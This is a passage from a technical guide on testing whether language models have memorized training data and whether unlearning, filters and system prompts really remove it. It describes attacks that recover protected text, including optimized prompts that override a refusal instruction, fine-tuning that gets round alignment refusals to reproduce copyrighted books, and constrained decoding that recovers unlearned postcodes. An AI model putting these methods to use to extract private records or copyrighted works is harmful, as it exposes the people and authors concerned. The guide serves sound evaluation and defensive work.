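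Suppose the clinic with Dana Reyes's record drew 999 patient records at random before training and kept them out of the training data as controls. The tester scores each record by giving the model the words before the phone number and computing the probability of the number. With α at 1%, the p-value can be at most 10/1,000, so at most nine controls may score at least as high as the record under test. The record therefore has to exceed a threshold equal to the tenth-highest control score.

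Say the threshold is a probability of 0.0006. Dana's number has a probability of 0.02, and three controls score at least that high, so its p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The tester concludes that the model memorized the number. Another patient's number has a probability of 0.0004, and 25 controls score at least that high. Its p-value is 2.6%, so the tester makes no claim about it.

For other numbers of controls, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

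The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the model had not seen Dana's record either, the record's score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It would then have a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, however the scores are distributed. The clinic's random draw makes this assumption true by design.

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the control sets the clinic could have drawn. For 95% of those sets, the actual rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate also applies to each record separately, so a tester who checks 2,000 records that the model has not memorized should expect about 20 false alarms.

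The test limits false alarms but not misses. A score above the threshold is evidence of memorization, but a score below it is not evidence that the model has memorized nothing, because the weights may hold the second patient's number in a way that this prompt and this score don't detect. Developers who want to show that a mitigation worked hope for scores below the threshold, but those scores prove less than scores above it.

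### How much of Wikipedia OLMo 2 had memorized

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. As controls, they used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They ran the standard extraction test with the usual 50-token suffixes and again with 10-token ones. The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test would flag unseen passages.

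| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction (1.84/7.54 ≈ 24%). With the standard test's 50-token suffixes, the rate of successful guesses is almost zero, and the one control that the model reproduced contained older text.

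Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage, whereas generation probabilities let the tester set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. The calibrated memorization rate is the share of training passages above that threshold minus the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the threshold for 10-token suffixes was a probability of 0.95, because the model assigned some unseen passages a probability close to 1, and the calibrated rate was 1.06%. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was about nine in a million and the calibrated rate was 2.64%. The test therefore detected more memorization with long suffixes, even though the model reproduces them less often than short ones.

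Only five of the 5,000 controls reached a probability as high as nine in a million. Cooper and colleagues used a fixed minimum of 0.1% with near-verbatim beam search, which is more than 100 times higher.

### A census of four books

The conformal test estimates how much of a large collection a model has memorized. To measure how much of a single book it has memorized, Cooper and colleagues scored overlapping passages across the whole book, a procedure they call a census. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and paired each with a control, a book that the same author published after the training data was collected. The control for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* was *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025.

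A single book isn't a random sample, so the census has no false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before taking that score, the researchers removed quotations from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

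The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Each is a product of 50 token probabilities, and a typical probability of 0.38 per token gives 10⁻²¹. No passage of new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability than that. In *The Da Vinci Code*, passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the text. The share was lower for *The Hunger Games*, at 53.3%, and for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, at 31.3%. Only one passage in Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold, so a book can be in the training data with almost no detectable memorization.

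Most of this text would never appear in ordinary use. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing once. With 100,000 queries per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% counting near copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it exceeds the threshold and an attacker can obtain it within a stated number of queries.

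The lower figures are relevant to a claim about a chat service, and the 68.5% to a claim about published weights. Beam search, an alternative to sampling, also recovered near copies covering 2.3% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

The census depends on how good a match one book is. People discuss *The Da Vinci Code* all over the web, which may make its characters and phrases more predictable than those of a new novel even where the model hasn't memorized the wording. But the result doesn't depend on borderline cases, since passages above a threshold 100,000 times higher still covered 55.6% of the book.

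### When the prompt gives the answer away

Personal data is often easier to guess than prose. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much of its apparent leakage comes from clues in the prompt. They used email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of the mGPT models, the largest of which has 13 billion weights. They call their approach cue-resistant memorization, because it counts a correct answer as evidence only if the prompt contained little of it. They measure this overlap as

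cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of the target

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For email addresses, it treats the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two results, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "name: Dana Reyes, email:" and the address is danareyes@gmail.com. The prompt contains all nine letters of "danareyes" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The cue is (9 + 4)/14, or 0.93.

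The researchers first prompted the models with the 100 tokens that preceded each item in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the completed phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the cue was below 0.5, the models completed almost no email addresses in any language.

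They also asked the models for the details of named people. The largest model gave the correct email address for about 0.06% of the prompts that asked for one. About 80% of those correct addresses were at Gmail, mostly in formats that anyone could guess from the name.

The most convincing evidence comes from a comparison with 16,826 items that were not in the training data. At every cue level, the model completed about the same share of these as of training items. This comparison is better evidence than the cutoff because a strong cue doesn't rule out memorization. A model that could have guessed Dana's address may also have memorized it, and a tester who discards every high-cue item would miss this.

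These results cover greedy decoding and text from pretraining. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or attacks that use the weights. In one of the exceptions, the largest model completed a phone number in the English data with a cue of only 0.20, which is hard to explain as a guess.

### When the answer is common anyway

A suffix can also be easy to produce because it is common everywhere. A model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may just be using a familiar placeholder name. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose counting a suffix s as memorized with its prefix p only if it meets two conditions:

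- P(s | p) > m, so the model is reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix
- P(s | p) / P(s) > n, so the suffix is much more likely after that prefix than after other text

To estimate P(s), they average the suffix's probability over 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. They set n by computing the same ratio for phrases known to be easy to predict. The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", a well-known Watergate figure, had a ratio of 3, while the label "South Atlantic Sea Zone" in a line of code had a ratio of 4,052.

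In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The highest figures were for four-token names. About 40% failed even in a set of 50-token suffixes whose full sequences occur only once in the Pile.

Those sequences may still be memorized. If a model has memorized a software license so strongly that it produces the license even after unrelated prompts, P(s) is high and the ratio is low. The ratio can also be high without memorization. "Paris" is far more likely after "The capital of France is" than after random text, and Dana's Gmail address is far more likely after her name. Tiwari and colleagues compared the ratio with the effect of retraining a small model without each of 50 sequences and found a correlation of 0.71. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking texts, but, as they note, the threshold n does not guarantee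 any particular false-positive rate.

### Hidden memorization and false alarms together

The sampling and near-verbatim experiments found memorized text that the standard test had missed, while these two papers find that much apparent memorization is guesswork. Both can be true because some of the text a model produces is a good guess, while its weights also store other text that it doesn't produce.

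The OLMo 2 experiment shows both errors in one model. The 10-token test counted guesses as memorization, and the 50-token test missed most of the passages found using calibrated probabilities. The kind of text also matters, because millions of people have quoted and copied parts of a bestseller, while a private email address may occur on a single page.

Cooper rejects the 85–90% figure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* but still thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could uncover huge amounts of memorized copyrighted text in the leading commercial models. The models may have memorized the text even though the paper's measurement is invalid.

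### Comparing protected texts with controls before and after

To judge a mitigation, a tester should score protected texts and controls on the original model and again on the treated one. Suppose the tester records the share of texts that each model produces at least once in 1,000 samples, with these results for three mitigations:

| Model | Protected texts | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
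| Original | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Mitigation A | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Mitigation B | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| Mitigation C | 1% | 5% | −4 points |

A and B both halve the leak rate for protected texts. A removes most of the effect of training on them. B mostly makes the model worse at producing any text of this kind, and the model still produces the protected texts more often than similar text it never saw. C makes the model produce the protected texts less often than text it never saw, which may itself reveal which texts were protected.

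Without controls, a tester might also have rejected A because 6% of the texts still appear, even though guessing alone could account for 5%. Tiwari and colleagues similarly expect unlearning to fail mostly on text that is common anyway.

The tester has to calculate a new threshold for the treated model. Suppose a protected passage has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the threshold is 10⁻⁸. A mitigation then makes every passage ten million times less probable. The protected passage falls to 10⁻¹², far below the old threshold, but the new threshold is 10⁻¹⁵. The passage keeps its rank among the controls, so its p-value doesn't change. Someone who can only sample from the model will find the passage much harder to extract, but anyone who can read the probabilities can identify it as easily as before.

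The whole set of p-values is more informative than the number of texts that pass the threshold. If the protected texts now score like controls, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose none of 200 protected texts passes the 1% threshold, but half have p-values below 0.2. As a group they still score well above the controls, even though the evidence about each text is weak. If most of the p-values are close to 1, the mitigation has probably pushed the texts' scores below the normal level, as in C.

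Scoring texts by their probability under top-k sampling can hide such suppression. With k at 40, 89.6% of the 50-token Wikipedia controls had a probability of exactly zero, so a suppressed text would look like most of the controls. Probabilities over the whole vocabulary avoid this problem because they are never zero.

### How poor controls distort the result

Controls that contain training text score high and raise the threshold, so fewer protected texts exceed it and a mitigation looks more complete than it is. Cooper and colleagues checked their 5,000 Wikipedia controls and found 12 that contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. A developer who left them in could have missed most of the text still memorized after a mitigation.

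It is hard to be sure that a model has never seen a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and found 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data. Models retrained on the remaining data still completed about 40% of the sequences. After stricter filtering that also removed partial matches, retrained models completed about 1%. Most of the sequences they could still complete had near-copies in the data or followed a simple pattern, such as counting.

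Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on small overlapping fragments of texts, each too short to count as a match, and the models learned to complete the texts. They conclude that no single match length can define whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues answer that near-copies count as training text, so completing them is evidence of memorization, not an argument against extraction tests. Both arguments mean that an auditor should not approve a control based only on a search for exact copies.

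A sensible check is to read the highest-scoring controls and look for earlier sources. The tester should remove only controls with a confirmed source, because removing others just for scoring high would lower the threshold and create false alarms.

Controls that are harder to predict than the protected texts cause the opposite error. Suppose the protected texts are standard appointment letters and the controls are personal emails. The model can guess much of a standard letter, so the letters exceed the threshold even if it has memorized none of them. A mitigation that removed all memorization of the letters would still appear to have failed. These controls can also make a bad mitigation look effective. If their leak rate starts near zero, it can barely fall, so a general loss of ability lowers only the leak rate for the letters, as successful forgetting would.

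The developer can also spoil good controls. Many unlearning methods continue to train the model on other text to preserve its abilities. If that text includes the controls, their scores rise, and the protected texts seem less memorized by comparison. The tester should therefore keep the controls away from the developer, like any held-out measure.

Setting records aside at random before training avoids most of these problems, but it can't be done for a finished model. Some texts also have no close match to compare against. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. For such texts, they suggest using a broader comparison, such as other mysteries that were not in the training data, and describing the controls clearly so that readers can judge how much the result depends on them.

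## Testing with changed prompts and changed models

Comparing protected texts with controls shows whether a score reflects memorization, but only for the prompt and model tested. Many mitigations train on a fixed set of prompts, each consisting of the words before a protected text. This training may break only the link between that prompt and the text, so that a different prompt still extracts it. Even if no prompt extracts the text, a small change to the weights may bring it back. Testing a chat service therefore requires varying the prompts as well as the measure, and testing published weights also requires changing the model.

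### A thousand versions of each prompt

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested three methods that alter a trained model: gradient ascent; sparse fine-tuning, which adjusts only the 0.1% of weights that matter most for the protected text; and neuron pruning, which switches off 0.1% of the network's units. They used GPT-Neo 125M, and each test text had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix that the model had memorized.

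After applying each method, the researchers changed the prefix in two ways. They moved its start or end, which shortened the prompt or added up to 20 tokens of the suffix, and they replaced one word at a time with a similar word. This produced about 1,000 altered prompts per text. The table shows the average number of tokens of the memorized text that the model then reproduced exactly. For the altered prompts, the average includes only the highest number for each text.

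| Method | Original prompt | Best with start or end moved | Best with a word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of texts that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Pruning held up better, but the pruned model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive text, so part of its advantage may come from damage to the model.

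The comparison favors the altered prompts because it sets one attempt with the original prompt against the best of about 1,000 attempts with altered ones. If each prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a short item by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 prompts will produce it. Controls therefore need as many altered prompts as the protected texts. Luck matters much less for a 50-token suffix. One of the test texts contains a long code of random-looking letters and digits. After gradient ascent, the model got the code wrong with the original prompt but reproduced it perfectly when Huang and colleagues cut a few characters from the start of the prompt. A model can't produce such a code by luck, so the weights must still have contained it.

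Small changes work because the model doesn't store a passage under one exact string of tokens. In a separate experiment, Pythia 6.9B completed the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book even with a different house number or street name, but not when "glad" replaced "proud". It is hard to predict which changes will matter, so a tester has to try many.

### The Microsoft and UMass study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reports recovering supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. eSecurity Planet reported the figure in December 2026 in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts*.

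They trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU, the benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the authors, which left 40 questions for the test. Two of the methods were NPO and a simplified version of it called SimNPO. The other two were AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the protected text.

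A second language model turned every question into attack prompts of eight types, including role-play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and rewrote prompts that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table compares the success rate with Forget Quality, which measures how closely the model's behavior on the 40 questions resembles that of a model trained without the two authors. A Forget Quality near 1 is good.

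| Model | Forget Quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Clever prompting seems to explain little of the contrast between the near-perfect Forget Quality and the high success rate. One of the eight prompt types simply asked the question and requested a full factual answer, and it succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts did worse, at 45–70%. The two results may therefore differ mainly because they measure different things. A success rate for the unaltered questions would settle this, but Gupta and colleagues don't report one.

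They also don't report how often the attacks succeed on a model that never saw the two authors, and that rate may be high. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) found that, on the same 40 questions, a retrained model correctly gave the first author's gender and birthplace. That birthplace is the main example of recovery in the Microsoft and UMass paper. The author is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the model answered that he was born in Kuwait City.

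Gupta and colleagues checked by hand a response to a question about the occupations of the author's parents. The original model had answered this question exactly, and it was the first such question that the retrained model couldn't answer. The true answer is a florist and a game developer, but the SimNPO model named an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this wrong answer 0.739 and counted it as a leak.

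They checked ten responses by hand, and the judge's verdict was right for seven. It counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed a real leak that scored 0.190. They acknowledge that ten cases are too few to estimate the error rate. They also cite a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-L is also high for a well-formed sentence with the wrong facts.

Some of the recovery is clearly genuine, since one attack made the NPO model repeat, word for word, a 27-word answer about how the second author's parents had influenced his writing. But the 84.3% is not the share of forgotten facts that the attacks recovered, and without a score for the retrained model, we can't tell how much of it depends on training on the two authors.

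The paper's most reassuring result is equally uncertain. When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. For this test, they identified leaks using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 instead of the judge. If the models answered in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, even a correct answer in Arabic would have scored close to zero.

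### Searching for the shortest prompt

Instead of rewriting a prompt by hand or with another model, a tester with access to the weights can search for one automatically. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text exactly under greedy decoding. They then calculate the adversarial compression ratio:

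ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt

A text from the training data counts as memorized under this test if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it is above 1. The idea is that a prompt shorter than the text can't spell it out, so the weights must supply the rest. The search for this prompt starts from a few random tokens and uses the model's gradients to choose which ones to swap. It tries a shorter prompt after each success and a longer one after each failure. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the text is gone.

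This test found memorization that ordinary prompts had missed. A small model, Phi-1.5, was trained on the TOFU questions and then made to unlearn 5% of them by gradient ascent. After 16 steps it could no longer complete any of the unlearned answers exactly, but the search could still compress a considerable share of them. In the Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, nearly as much text was compressible after unlearning as before. Schwarzschild and colleagues also attacked this model with prompts that pushed it to answer but contained no hint of the answer. With these prompts, it answered 57% of the Harry Potter questions correctly before unlearning and 50% afterwards.

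The ratio also detected memorization that a system prompt had hidden. In one example, Llama 2 refused when instructed not to give famous quotations, but adding about as many optimized tokens as before brought back the same quotation. This is expected, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

To check for false alarms, they tested 100 random strings and a set of news sentences published after the models' training. None had a ratio above 1. But Cooper and colleagues later found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the model could not have seen, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The prompt reuses some of the remark's words, which the definition allows. Cooper and colleagues also had to modify the published code, which did not compare the model's output with the target before reporting success.

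Memorized quotations still have much higher ratios than news, but the one remark with a ratio of 1.05 means that a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't prove memorization. The 17-token hockey quotation from the same experiment had a ratio of only 1.21. Running the search on matched controls and using the ratio as the score in a conformal test gives a better threshold.

For unlearning, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares the ratios of the unlearned texts with those of training texts that the model should keep. This shows whether the mitigation specifically affected the unlearned texts, but determining how far their ratios should fall requires texts the model never saw.

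The search requires the protected text in advance, so a tester can use it to examine the weights, but a stranger couldn't use it to discover a secret. A variant in the same paper looks for a single string of up to 100 tokens that helps extract many texts. A tester can find this string using half of the protected texts and try it on the other half. The string can't contain the answers to texts that weren't used in the search, so any success on them must come from the model, through memorization or guessing.

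### Fine-tuning that brings back books

Changing the model can reveal much more than changing the prompt. The largest published example is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the study of copyrighted books whose headline figure Cooper criticized. In it, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books. All three had been aligned, meaning trained to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and all refused direct requests for long passages.

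The researchers fine-tuned the models to expand summaries of book excerpts into full text. In one experiment, the fine-tuning texts were other books by the same author as the test book. In another, they were novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other authors. The second design rules out the simplest objection, that the models learned the test books' text during fine-tuning, because they can't learn the text of another author's book from Murakami's novels.

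Their measure, book memorization coverage, is the percentage of a book's words that fall inside at least one matching run of five or more words. The average results were:

| What was compared with the book | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Outputs of GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.36% |
| Outputs after fine-tuning on the same author | 35.24% |
| Outputs after fine-tuning on Murakami | 48.54% |
| An unrelated book | 0.90% |
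| Fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book | 11.10% |

The last two rows show estimates of how much coverage arises by chance. The second is higher than GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuned models write more like novelists and so use more of the short phrases that novels share. Part of the increase over the original GPT-4o may therefore come from a change of style.

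Neither estimate fully answers Cooper's objection, because a model that writes from the summary of an unrelated book gets no names, events or phrases from the book under test.

Long matches are better evidence of memorization than short ones. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Such runs covered far less of most other books. When the models were trained on Murakami, these runs made up only 5.6% of the covered text, or roughly 3% of an average book.

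Two further comparisons suggest that fine-tuning uncovers text that was already in the weights. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories in the same format, the models produced almost no long copies of *The Handmaid's Tale*, so learning to expand summaries is not enough by itself to cause the copying. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels produced about as much copying as fine-tuning on Murakami. The researchers think this is because the models had already seen Woolf's novels in pretraining, so training on them again reactivates stored text.

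The other comparison used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without alignment training. Coverage reached 92% in the base model. In the aligned version, coverage of the test books was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so alignment had hidden much of the text without removing it.

These results concern alignment in general, not a mitigation aimed at particular passages, and famous books are much more widely copied than private records. But the results show that a company offering fine-tuning as a service can't rely on tests of the unmodified model. Output filters still helped somewhat. Google's filter still blocked many of Gemini's responses after fine-tuning, because it works separately from the weights.

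### Relearning from a few related facts

Someone who knows part of the protected data may be able to recover the rest by fine-tuning the model on that part. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then asked them about other facts of the same kind. Accuracy on the other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

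The design is convincing because the second group of facts could not be inferred from the first. If a tester fine-tunes a model on Dana Reyes's phone number and then asks for it, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had already memorized the number, because the fine-tuning could have taught it. But if the model gives Dana's number after being fine-tuned only on other patients' numbers, hers was probably in the weights before the fine-tuning.

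In November 2026 Anthropic published research that looked for hidden knowledge inside unlearned models. 新智元 reports that it covered 23 models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Some models scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the wording of the four answers, instead of asking for a letter. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

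In several models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again. This doesn't help an attacker, because anyone who has the original weights can query the original model. It is useful as a diagnosis because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers themselves, so the answers were probably still stored elsewhere in the model.

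For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, canceling a single shift that unlearning had caused in the network's internal signals was enough to recover many answers. The share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is stronger evidence of hiding because canceling the same shift for every question adds no information about any particular answer. However, the questions test general knowledge found in many documents, and a phone number from a single email may be easier to remove.

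### Rounding the weights

An unlearned model can also change without an attack. People often quantize models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit format, for example, allows only 16 different values in each group of weights.

This can undo unlearning that relies on small adjustments. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.53 to 0.51. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. A change remains after rounding only if the weight crosses a rounding boundary. If unlearning moves every weight by 0.02 and the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, about one in five will cross a boundary. The other four in five will round to the same values as they would have without unlearning.

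The test takes little work because it needs no training and no knowledge of the protected text. The tester quantizes the original, treated and retrained models in the same way and repeats the extraction tests on each. The comparison is needed because quantization also makes models less accurate in general. A leak rate that stays low after quantization is weak evidence of removal if the quantized original has also stopped producing the text. Developers can make unlearning hold after quantization by changing the weights more, but this is more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

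### A fair comparison for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model new things, so a better score afterwards does not by itself show that the model had retained the protected text. The solution is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw that text and compare the scores.

Suppose a clinic wants its model to forget 600 patient records, including the name of each patient's doctor. After unlearning, the model names the right doctor for 2% of the patients. A tester then fine-tunes it on 100 of the records, and it names the right doctor for 21% of the other 500 patients. The increase may come from recovered memorization, but the 100 records could also help the model guess, because they show which doctors work at the clinic and which of them see children or treat diabetes. To measure the effect of guessing, the tester fine-tunes the retrained model, which was trained without the 600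 records, on the same 100 records.

If the retrained model also goes from 2% to about 19%, nearly all of the treated model's improvement is new learning, and at most a couple of percentage points come from hidden memory. If the retrained model reaches only 4%, the treated model must have kept a good deal of information about the 500 patients. The important comparison is between the two models' scores after fine-tuning, not the treated model's scores before and after.

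The tester should train both models on the same examples in the same order, with the same number of steps and the same step size. The tester should also repeat the comparison with different random selections of records, because the result of one short run can depend on the selection. It also helps to record the scores throughout the run. If the treated model reaches 15% after ten steps and the retrained model takes 200, the treated model had a head start, even if both end up at the same level.

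*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same amount of fine-tuning to unlearned versions of four models and tested them on hazardous knowledge. In one case, the fine-tuning partly repaired a model that had broken down, instead of restoring the knowledge that unlearning had targeted. When a mitigation has damaged a model, a tester can check for this by also asking about things the model was supposed to keep. If those scores rise by the same amount, fine-tuning has probably repaired the model's general ability.

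It is also a mistake to treat a broken model as safe, because its low scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone. Three of the unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had broken down, and they stayed broken after fine-tuning, regaining at most 1.2 percentage points.

When no retrained model exists, the tester can use records that the clinic set aside before training as a substitute. The tester fine-tunes the treated model on some records from protected patients and some from set-aside patients, then asks it about other patients from each group. What the model learns about the clinic in general should improve its answers equally for both groups, so a larger improvement for the protected patients suggests that the model still has hidden memory of their records.

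### Adaptive attacks on each kind of mitigation

A fixed list of prompts or fine-tuning runs becomes less informative once developers know it, because they can train against it. An adaptive attack is designed for the specific mitigation and targets the places where it is likely to fail. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, use prompts fixed in advance. It found no standard benchmark that tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method.

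*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how knowing the format of private data can help an attacker recover it after unlearning. The researchers trained a model to forget people's postcodes by gradient ascent, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. The model then answered with nonsense and got a forgetting score of 100%. But when the researchers allowed only tokens that fit the postcode format and took the most probable of these at each step, they recovered 97% of the postcodes. Unlearning had made nonsense more probable than the right postcode, but the right postcode was still more probable than the wrong ones.

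Guessing can't explain this result, because a guesser would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting even four unknown digits right. The attack requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so it is mainly a threat when the weights are public.

Other mitigations have different weak points. The table lists a reasonable starting point for each.

| Mitigation | What the attacker can exploit | Test to add |
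|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | The software recognizes only certain formats | Records with details in unusual formats |
| Deduplication | One copy, and often near-copies, remain | Longer prompts, and a search for near-verbatim copies |
| Goldfish loss | The model still trains on most tokens | Supply the skipped tokens and measure recall of the others |
| Differential privacy | The guarantee weakens when a text recurs | Details that appear in many training sequences |
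| Training against a similarity score | The model may have learned only to respond differently | Altered prompts, repeated sampling and a held-out measure |
| Unlearning | The right answer may still rank above other plausible ones | Restricted output formats, relearning and quantization |
| System prompt | The instruction competes with the user's text | Automatically optimized prompts, or no system prompt if the weights are public |
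| Output filter | The filter matches only listed wording | Requests for the text in another form, as with Copilot, or no filter if the weights are public |

If a model was trained with differential privacy, a successful attack on a text that occurs only once would point to an error in the training code or in the calculation of ε, because the guarantee covers every possible attack. The other mitigations in the table have no such guarantee, so even if one attack fails, another might succeed.

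Even that conclusion requires an attack that works, so the tester should first run the attack on the original model, without the mitigation. If it extracts 30% of the protected texts from the original model and 1% from the treated model, the mitigation has made a difference. If it extracts 1% from both, the attack is too weak to test the mitigation. For output filters and system prompts, the original model is the same model with the filter or instruction switched off.

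The tester also has to design the attack on different texts from those used for the final score. Someone who tries 50 ways of restricting the output and reports the best one has tuned the attack to those particular records, just as a developer can tune a mitigation to a metric. The tester can avoid this by choosing the method on one half of the protected texts and reporting its result on the other half. The tester should also run the final attack on the controls, with the same number of prompts, samples and training steps.

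## Testing the most exposed records with membership inference

All of these attacks try to make the model output protected text. A model can withstand them and still respond differently to a record it trained on. It may assign Dana Reyes's record a slightly higher probability than it would have without training on it, even if no prompt extracts her phone number. Membership inference uses such differences to decide whether a record was in the training data. A correct answer is evidence that a mitigation left information about the record in the weights.

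*Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post by researchers at the browser company Brave, presents membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model trained on a given record or that it did not. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

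Membership inference can identify training texts that are impractical to extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked a model with 140 million parameters and selected the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs of membership. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

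A membership signal can also help an attacker extract text. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri compared a model's token probabilities with those of a smaller reference model. At each step they chose the token whose probability was highest relative to the smaller model's, instead of the most probable token. This recovered some 10-token suffixes in which greedy decoding got one or two tokens wrong. They estimate that about 90% of training sequences are partly memorized in this sense, but the figure needs a control, because a model also predicts many tokens of unseen text correctly.

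### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold works badly because some texts, such as standard appointment letters, are easy to predict without memorization. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, solves this by making a separate comparison for each record:

1. The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target model, on random samples of similar data. About half of the samples include the record.
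2. The attacker computes each reference model's loss on the record.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the losses of the models that trained on the record, and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
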